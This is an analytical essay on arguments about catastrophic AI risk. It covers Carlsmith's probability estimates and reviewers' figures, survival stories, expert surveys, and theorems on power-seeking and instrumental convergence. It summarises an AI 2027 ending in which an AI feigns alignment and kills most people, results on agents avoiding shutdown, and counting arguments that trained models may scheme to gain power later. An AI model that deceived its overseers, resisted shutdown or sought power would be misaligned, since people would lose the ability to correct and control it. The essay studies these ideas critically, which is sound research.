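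By 2022, critics had shown that GPT-3 made silly mistakes, such as failing to count the trophies on a table after somebody adds one to two. In the older exchange, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making these mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and GPT-5 could solve harder ones. Pinker was wrong about this, which weakens his argument that such models were crippled by having no model of the world.

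Pinker had said in advance that even if the mistakes disappeared, it would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence. That is consistent, but it means the success of later models could not count against his main view. Andreessen complains that the views of people who fear AI are untestable in the same way. Pinker did admit at the time that large networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

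He applies the word "preposterous" to whole scenarios, and his first example is the paperclip maximiser, which some of the most worried writers no longer rely on. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticises a more recent scenario. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, an AI system pretends to be aligned, covers the prairies with factories, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. This does sound absurd, but that doesn't show which step is wrong. Aaronson pointed out that the projection that COVID-19 would spread across the world seemed absurd in February 2020 and obvious a month later. He also conceded that dismissing such projections is often right, as it was with the Y2K computer bug and with many outbreaks that fizzled out.

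The scenario also assumes much more than Alexander's argument about GPT models supports. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Alexander's appeal to common sense supports a claim about direction, but an AI takeover by 2030 also requires great speed. GPT-6 being smarter than GPT-3 is little evidence of whether factories could spread across a continent in a few months.

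Pinker wrote in his first letter that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who wins over an audience. He and Alexander could list the abilities that the *AI 2027* ending requires, such as running a factory without people or deceiving testers for months, and each write down by what year they expect an AI system to have them.

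## Putting a probability on each premise

If Pinker and Alexander each wrote down a date for every ability in the *AI 2027* ending, they would learn where they disagree. To learn how much any one disagreement changes the chance of a catastrophe, someone has to give every step of the argument a probability and combine the probabilities. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

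### Six premises, multiplied

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. His premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes the earlier premises are true.

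1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
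6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise comes from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead, which is close to what Pinker expects. On the third, Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for good performance and don't directly control what the systems aim at. But a company only needs a system that behaves in the circumstances it will actually meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking may achieve that. To fake good behaviour, a system would have to care about being deployed and fool people who are looking for this deception. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times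 the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding 15 points to each, with a cap of 100%, raises the product to about 18%, and subtracting 15 points from each lowers it to 0.8%. The evidence available in 2021 probably could not have shown that 40% was right for the third premise and 55% was wrong. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got products from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

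In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Modest increases in five of the premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to do this with the sixth unchanged at 95%. But his update gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he now considered more likely.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked other people to assess the same premises. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or lower. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with outstanding records on short-range questions, to assess the premises. They answered alone, challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and then gave final answers in May.

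The table shows the superforecasters' medians next to the answers from Carlsmith and three reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later left OpenAI and now campaigns about AI risk.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Engineer | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
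| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | no answer | 70% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI with Carlsmith's numbers and 10.4% with the superforecasters' medians, which is practically the same. But Carlsmith thinks such a disaster would have a 38% chance of growing into an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. So the dispute is mostly about whether people could recover from a very bad failure, and much less about whether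 AI will be powerful or hard to align.

Part of the gap comes from differences in values rather than forecasts, because the sixth premise is about how bad it would be if AI systems permanently took over from people. One reviewer gave this premise a 50% probability because the systems' values might be only slightly wrong and might even be better than ours. Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' estimates, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions.

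Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anybody would build APS systems by 2070, and suspected that learning how to build them would also teach developers how to set the systems' goals. The engineer thought such systems were very likely but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached a trillion dollars. AI has become far more capable since they answered, which should change Wallace's estimate much more than the engineer's. If Wallace now gave the first premise 90% and changed nothing else, the total would rise to about 15%. The engineer had already given it 90%, and would have more reason to change after a serious accident that companies and governments ignored.

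Three sets of answers are hard to compare with the rest because Nate Soares restructured the argument, an anonymous academic may have misread the last premise, and David Thorstad's numbers were extremely low. The other nine reviewers agreed fairly well on the second and sixth premises, all giving them at least 50%. Their answers on the others varied widely, from 10% to 90% on the first, 15% to 80% on the third, 10% to 95% on the fourth and 20% to 95% on the fifth.

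Thorstad reached 0.00002% mainly by giving the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. He has since argued that the premises require AI systems to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that nobody has shown they would. This supports a low number, but hardly one this low. If there is even a 1% chance that his reasoning is mistaken and Carlsmith's original 5% is right, the risk is at least 0.05%, more than two thousand times his figure. The same objection applies to putting the chance of survival at one in five million.

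### Four ways to survive

In Carlsmith's version, a reader unconvinced by the premises will conclude that humanity is probably safe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. They describe four routes to survival and raise a difficulty for each.

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful system. But AI systems may help to improve AI, and millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons.
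- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But each company and country has a reason to carry on, and the ban would have to last.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals lead them to leave people alone. But they may compete with people for resources, and people plan to control them.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them. But safety methods will sometimes lag behind new abilities, and over a long enough time these dangerous periods add up.

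Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. Cappelen and colleagues think that any reasonable set of numbers gives at least a 5% chance of destruction. Someone who is 80% sure of one of the two plateaus still needs to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to get below 5%.

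The paper also compares an optimist who gives each route to survival a 90% chance with a pessimist who gives each 10%. The optimist's chance of destruction is 0.01% and the pessimist's is 66%. The paper describes this as a 6,561-fold disagreement about survival, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of less than three, so the apparent size of the disagreement depends on which outcome is reported.

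Mathematically, this is the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's. Each of his premises is the failure of some way of staying safe, and in an appendix he rewrites them in that form, giving chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% that the respective dangers don't appear. The overall risk is still 5%. A person with settled and consistent opinions would get the same answer from either list.

Few people have settled opinions on these questions, so the choice of list can determine their answer. Suppose a cautious reader assigns 20% to every large, unproven claim about the future. This reader gets a 0.006% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and 41% from the four survival stories. A reader who answers 50% to everything gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's list and 6% from the survival stories. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, which gives this second reader 12.5%.

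Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive instead of criticising stories about its destruction. This is useful for finding implicit premises, because a sceptic who expects things to go well must think that at least one route to survival will hold, and should be able to say which. But rewording a question does not provide evidence about the answer. A sceptic who cannot say which route will hold need not answer 20%, just as a worried person who cannot prove Carlsmith's premises need not give those 20%.

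Leaving something out of a list also affects the estimate. A catastrophe could happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, and adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve it. One possible fifth story is that people will be able to build powerful general agents but will find specialised tools more useful. Carlsmith gives this possibility its own premise, but Cappelen and colleagues have no obvious place for it.

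Soares objected that Carlsmith's structure understated the risk, because he thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Suppose developers must solve five problems, each with an 80% chance of going well if the previous ones did. The chance that all five go well is only about 33%. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly thought the report should ask how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, instead of how it could avoid one particular catastrophe. Avoiding disaster from the first dangerous system is not enough if many other groups can build one later.

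### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has a more general objection to long lists of premises, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything can seem unlikely if you divide it into enough stages and give each one a moderate probability. His example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each left Trump with about 2% overall, and he won. (One such win does not prove that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.)

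The first of three mistakes is to add too many stages while being reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. Giving six stages 90% each brings the total down to 53%, even if every stage is actually nearly certain.

The second mistake is to ignore the conditions. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, people handle AI competently, and the fourth and fifth premises each have a 10% chance of being true. In the other, people handle it badly, and each premise has a 90% chance. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming should give each premise 50% on its own, and may multiply these to get 25% for both. But if the fourth premise comes true, people are probably handling AI badly, which raises the chance of the fifth to 82%, so the correct probability for both is 41%. The same mistake is possible with the survival stories, since a system whose goals conflict with ours will also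 be harder to oversee.

Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without their conditions. This matters little when he discusses whether each claim has good support, but anyone who multiplied the probabilities of the restated premises would be wrongly treating them as independent.

The third mistake is to forget that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, as in the example of the curious scientist.

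Some of the answers to Carlsmith's premises support the objection. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because multiplying a group's medians does not generally give the median of its members' totals, and Kokotajlo may have been allowing for routes that the premises leave out.

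Carlsmith knew about this objection when he wrote, and replies that some events really do require many things to happen. Stating an argument in one or two premises can make a complicated story seem simpler and more probable than it is. A bias in one estimation method does not show that another method is better. He also tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but he admits that this proves little because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

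Detailed stories can also bias people towards worry. After imagining several premises as true, a reader may find the next one too easy to believe. Carlsmith had some similar doubts about his own argument. It seemed to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and in his experience such visions are generally wrong. He also mentions that most of the people he discusses the subject with worry about it.

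So the fallacy is a reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't show that a direct guess would be more accurate. Forecasters could test this on ordinary questions that resolve within a year. Some would estimate the probability of an event directly, others would break it into three or six stages, and the organisers would compare their accuracy. The result might not carry over to events fifty years away, but each side now relies mostly on examples that suit it.

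### One question, several wordings

Wording can change the answer even when a question has only one step. Grace's project has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

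When asked how good or bad the effects of very capable AI would be, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The share rose to between 41.2% and 51.4% when they were asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to a passage quoted by IFLScience. Some of the difference is reasonable, because losing power is a broader category than dying out. It is harder to explain why the typical answer was 5% whether or not the question limited the catastrophe to the next hundred years. The answers are consistent if respondents thought it would happen soon or never, but they may also have paid little attention to the deadline.

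Dates varied much more. Grace and colleagues report that researchers on the whole gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. AI Impacts notes that these two questions have always produced very different answers. The date for tasks had become 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but that change was only about a fifth of the difference made by rewording the question.

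This bears on Carlsmith's first premise, which he based partly on expert opinion. The superforecasters show a similar gap, giving an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, though perhaps not by enough to explain why one estimate is twice the other. One forecaster gave two answers to a single premise, one for each reading of "strategic awareness".

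The newest survey, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander expects the numbers would be higher today. But the 2023 range for this kind of question already reached 51.4%, so "more than half" may not be an increase. Comparisons between years are useful only when the wording is the same.

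The surveys show that concern is common among people who build these systems and isn't confined to a few companies. They also show how unsure individual researchers are. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 59% of the researchers who expected more harm than good still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. But Kahneman and Klein would not expect expertise to help much with this kind of long-range judgement, and asking two thousand people does not give any of them the feedback they lack.

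### Moods with decimal points

Pinker dismisses numbers like these as "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor make the case at more length. They find no suitable reference class for an AI catastrophe and no well-tested model of one, such as astronomers have for the path of an asteroid, which leaves only personal judgement. A percentage makes that judgement look like a figure an insurer or an astronomer has calculated, and a government may give it the same weight.

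Carlsmith's own report shows how rough these estimates are, since his central estimate varies with his mood. The difference between 4% and 6% is not meaningful here. Multiplying the probabilities makes the problem worse in one way, because it turns six rough guesses into a single figure that people repeat without the guesses.

Carlsmith defends using numbers because the alternative, a phrase such as "significant risk", is no less subjective and is much harder to argue with. Wallace, the engineer and Kokotajlo could all have agreed that the risk is significant. Only by comparing their numbers can we see that Kokotajlo thinks it is about thirty times larger than the other two do, and that Wallace and the engineer disagree about nearly everything except the total. A sceptic who says that people would "probably" get a rogue system under control might mean 60% or 99.9%, and Cappelen and colleagues'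 calculation shows how much that difference matters.

This is a better defense of the numbers for the separate premises than of the total. If someone puts 5% or 40% on the fifth premise, an opponent can see what to dispute, and the disagreement may lead to questions about nearer events whose answers would change somebody's mind. The total is useful for a decision only if the decision would be the same across the whole range of reasonable answers. A government that would pay for more safety research at a risk of either 1% or 10% doesn't need to know which is right. If it would support a ban at 10% but not at 1%, it can't use Carlsmith's estimate to decide, because his estimate varies with his mood over a range that includes both numbers.

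## Turning "most goals lead to power-seeking" into mathematics

Two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment will be hard and that some deployed systems will seek power harmfully, depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and gaining resources and technology. Several researchers have tried to prove the claim, which would remove the need to guess its probability. Their theorems concern simple, idealised agents, but they help to show which parts of the argument follow from logic and which depend on how AI systems get their goals.

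### Three claims in one

Bostrom's official statement of the thesis, from 2012, begins with the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. It goes on, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. Thorstad separates the two halves of this sentence and adds a stronger claim that the argument for existential risk needs:

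- power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization);
- a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power (Goal Pursuit);
- they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. An AI system that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. People often blur this distinction by saying that a system "will be incentivised" to gain something. They may mean that having it would be useful, which is easy to show, or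 that pursuing it would be worth what the system would give up, which is much harder to show.

Some people reply that the drawbacks of seeking power would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because greater ability does reduce some drawbacks. A system that could earn a fortune in a minute would give up very little of almost anything else it wanted. But greater ability wouldn't make an agent that cares about people mind harming them any less.

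Similarly, an agent can pursue power without doing so catastrophically. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that catastrophic scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no such goal. But having several goals is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent could want paperclips, staples and drawing pins and still not care about people. Its safety depends on whether it cares about anything that a seizure of power would destroy.

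### A fork, a corridor and five rooms

The best-known attempt at a proof is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021), which uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that moves it to another state or keeps it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total. Turner and his co-authors use optimal policies as a stand-in for high intelligence.

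In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with five rooms. The agent can stay in any room for as long as it likes, but it can't stay in the corridor or at the fork. That leaves six states where it can settle: shutdown and the five rooms. A very patient agent gives little weight to rewards along the way, so it goes to whichever of the six has the highest reward. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, all six are equally likely to have the highest, and the agent prefers shutdown one time in six.

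Patient agents choose shutdown much less often. An agent with a discount rate of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the corridor and prefers shutdown half of the time. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with discount rate γ chooses shutdown with probability 1/2 − γ/3. This is 20% when γ is 0.9.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they take the value *V\** of the best policy from that state and average it over possible reward functions:

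POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts the state's own reward, *R*(*s*), because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front converts a total over all future time into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. For a very patient agent, the corridor has a power of 5/6, the average value of the highest of five random numbers.

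### What "most" means

So far the example has assumed random rewards, but Turner and colleagues found a way to drop this assumption. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and the rooms are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the agent prefers to shut down. There are 720 ways to assign these six numbers to the six places, called permutations. Shutdown gets the 100 in 120 of them, and in the other 600 a patient agent chooses the corridor. The result is the same for any six different numbers. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for any reward function, more of its permutations favour that action than the alternative.

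Their proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose that one action leads to a set of possible futures, and the other leads to a set that contains a relabelled copy of them. Swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set, and more do if it offers something extra that is worth having. It follows that very patient agents tend not to end up in any one particular state when they could settle in several others. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. The same is true in Pac-Man if one treats "game over" as such a state. Most ways of assigning rewards give a patient player a reason to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

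Optimal agents don't necessarily go where they have more power. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one path leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the path to less power is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because the other path is usually a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states explicitly that it does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Real agents seldom have a complete view of their surroundings, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dealt with much of this by extending the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose behaviour can be redirected by giving them a different target. In the fork example, suppose a clumsy agent goes to its favourite place 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the six places at random. Averaged over all possible favourites,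 it still ends up in shutdown one time in six, because the clumsiness favours no place over another. The result depends on the symmetry between the places, so the objection that real AI systems are imperfect does little to weaken the argument.

### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad makes three objections. The first, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In the example, the agent usually chooses the corridor, but there are no people in the rooms for it to harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. Their definition of power also covers power sought for harmless aims, since an agent that wants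 to save the whales would want to be in a better position to do so.

This objection succeeds against anyone who presents the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. The theorem still matters to the argument, because many sceptics rely on our being able to switch a system off. If a system already has dangerous goals, a tendency to avoid shutdown makes it harder to stop. But the theorem gives no reason to expect those goals.

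Thorstad's second objection is that the threat lacks "durability", because it may be easy to fix. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states, there are now 25 places where the agent could settle, and a patient agent with random rewards goes to Dreamland 80% of the time. If we take the theorem at face value, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

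Arguably, a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. If it gives all twenty states the same reward, the chance of going to Dreamland falls back to one in six. The same argument applies to the rooms, and if the agent sees no difference between them either, it chooses shutdown half of the time. The table shows how the answer changes with other details of the example.

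| Version of the example | Chance that the agent chooses shutdown or Dreamland |
|---|---|
| Patient agent, five different rooms | 17% |
| Discount rate of 0.9 | 20% |
| Agent looks only one step ahead | 50% |
| Patient agent, but chance picks the room and the agent must stay there | 50% |
| Patient agent that sees no difference between the rooms | 50% |
| Twenty different Dreamland states instead of shutdown | 80% |
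| Twenty Dreamland states that the agent considers equally good | 17% |

The real world plausibly offers far more variety than Dreamland, as a defender of the theorem can say, but this claim rests on a judgement about which differences agents will care about. The theorem was supposed to work without such judgements. Carlsmith's premises and the four survival stories had a similar problem, because a reader's answer could depend on how somebody had divided up the possibilities.

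The third objection, which Thorstad calls motivational inertness, is the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them he would prefer a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would bring the proportion close to 100%, but it would not make him more dangerous. He could not easily have had most of those values, because his upbringing and moral reasoning led him to the ones he has.

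Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that the count treats all permutations equally, though some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn easily that disempowering humanity would be worse than shutting down. But a system can learn what people value without valuing it too, as the example of the con man showed. So neither the count nor Thorstad's reply shows what training will produce.

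Turner later became one of the theorem's harshest critics. He wrote a note in May 2023 on his blog post about the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorem, the reward function describes what the agent wants, but in real training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's internal numbers. The finished system may want something else or nothing in particular.

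### Random desires

Gallow starts from assumptions that favour Bostrom. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, exists and has desires, and that these are a random sample of all possible desires. He represents them by giving every possible world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. Each world's number has the same average, is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the others.

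On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in any one-off choice, even if one brings more money, technology or intelligence. This is consistent with Turner's theorem, as the table shows. When chance picks the room, the corridor leads to as many places as before, but the agent prefers it only half of the time. The corridor's appeal comes from being able to choose among the rooms afterwards.

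Gallow does find three biases. The most surprising is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which appears when Sia has three or more options. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a certain result is more often either very good or very bad. When Sia chooses among several acts, the best is usually a very good one. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that this bias favours gaining intelligence or technology, because the results are hard to predict.

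Another bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With random desires, the first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia waits 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues found something similar in a different framework.

Sia's last bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that Sia can keep them and later choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them gives it two worlds to choose from, while changing them gives it only one. There is a two in three chance that the best of these three worlds is one where it keeps its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires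 an agent to preserve its goals, since an agent that drops a goal no longer needs to take the means to it. Gallow gets a different answer because he has Sia rank future worlds by the desires it has now. A designer who wanted a system to accept correction would need its present desires to allow for that.

None of these biases leads directly to catastrophe. A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia with random desires is more likely to choose the roulette, because more of the possible plans begin with it. Sia might also have fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents create decisions to make. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone picking a number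 up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that catastrophe follows from our ignorance of an AI system's goals, but it isn't very reassuring. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow could reply that seizing control is only one of thousands of things Sia might do. The size of the risk would then depend on how we divide up Sia's options, which is the same difficulty Dreamland raises.

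### When more power is worth having

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea than Thorstad or Gallow and tries to find the conditions under which it is true. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

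If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. With some idealisation, this supports part of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that results from its doing nothing, and a surviving agent could get that lottery too by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option either, because the agent can ignore it.

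These results apply to positions that differ only in how much the agent can do. Gallow's roulette player faces a harder choice, because it must risk its life to get more options. Tarsney admits that few real choices are as simple as the ones he analyzes, since almost every act closes off some possibilities.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally can avoid the one it hates in the first position, but has a 1/12 chance of getting it in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/9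 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. Which position a random agent is likely to prefer therefore depends on whether such agents are mostly easy or hard to please.

The difficulty disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. So Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will be a good guide if future systems have a real chance of near-total control, but a poor one if they operate in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control and seeking it is dangerous. The prediction therefore depends on how far AI systems get ahead of everyone else, which we couldn't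 learn from the chess analogy.

Even absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't have to harm anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney's theorems therefore lead to human disempowerment only if we also assume that AI systems will want things that conflict with what people want.

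### Counting schemers

Researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to predict that AI systems will deceive their developers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a counting argument for expecting "schemers", models that perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it survive until it can act freely. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

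Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls hazy. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

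Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that learns a general rule has to treat new examples in a specific way, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything with new ones. There are "more" memorisers, so by the same reasoning networks should fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function picked at random from all those that answer the 992 correctly would, on average, get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Real networks do far better, and wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones even though they can represent more bad functions.

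Some networks do fit their training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding networks for failing on examples held back from training. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the rest, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, so it is clearly not equally likely to produce every network that fits the data.

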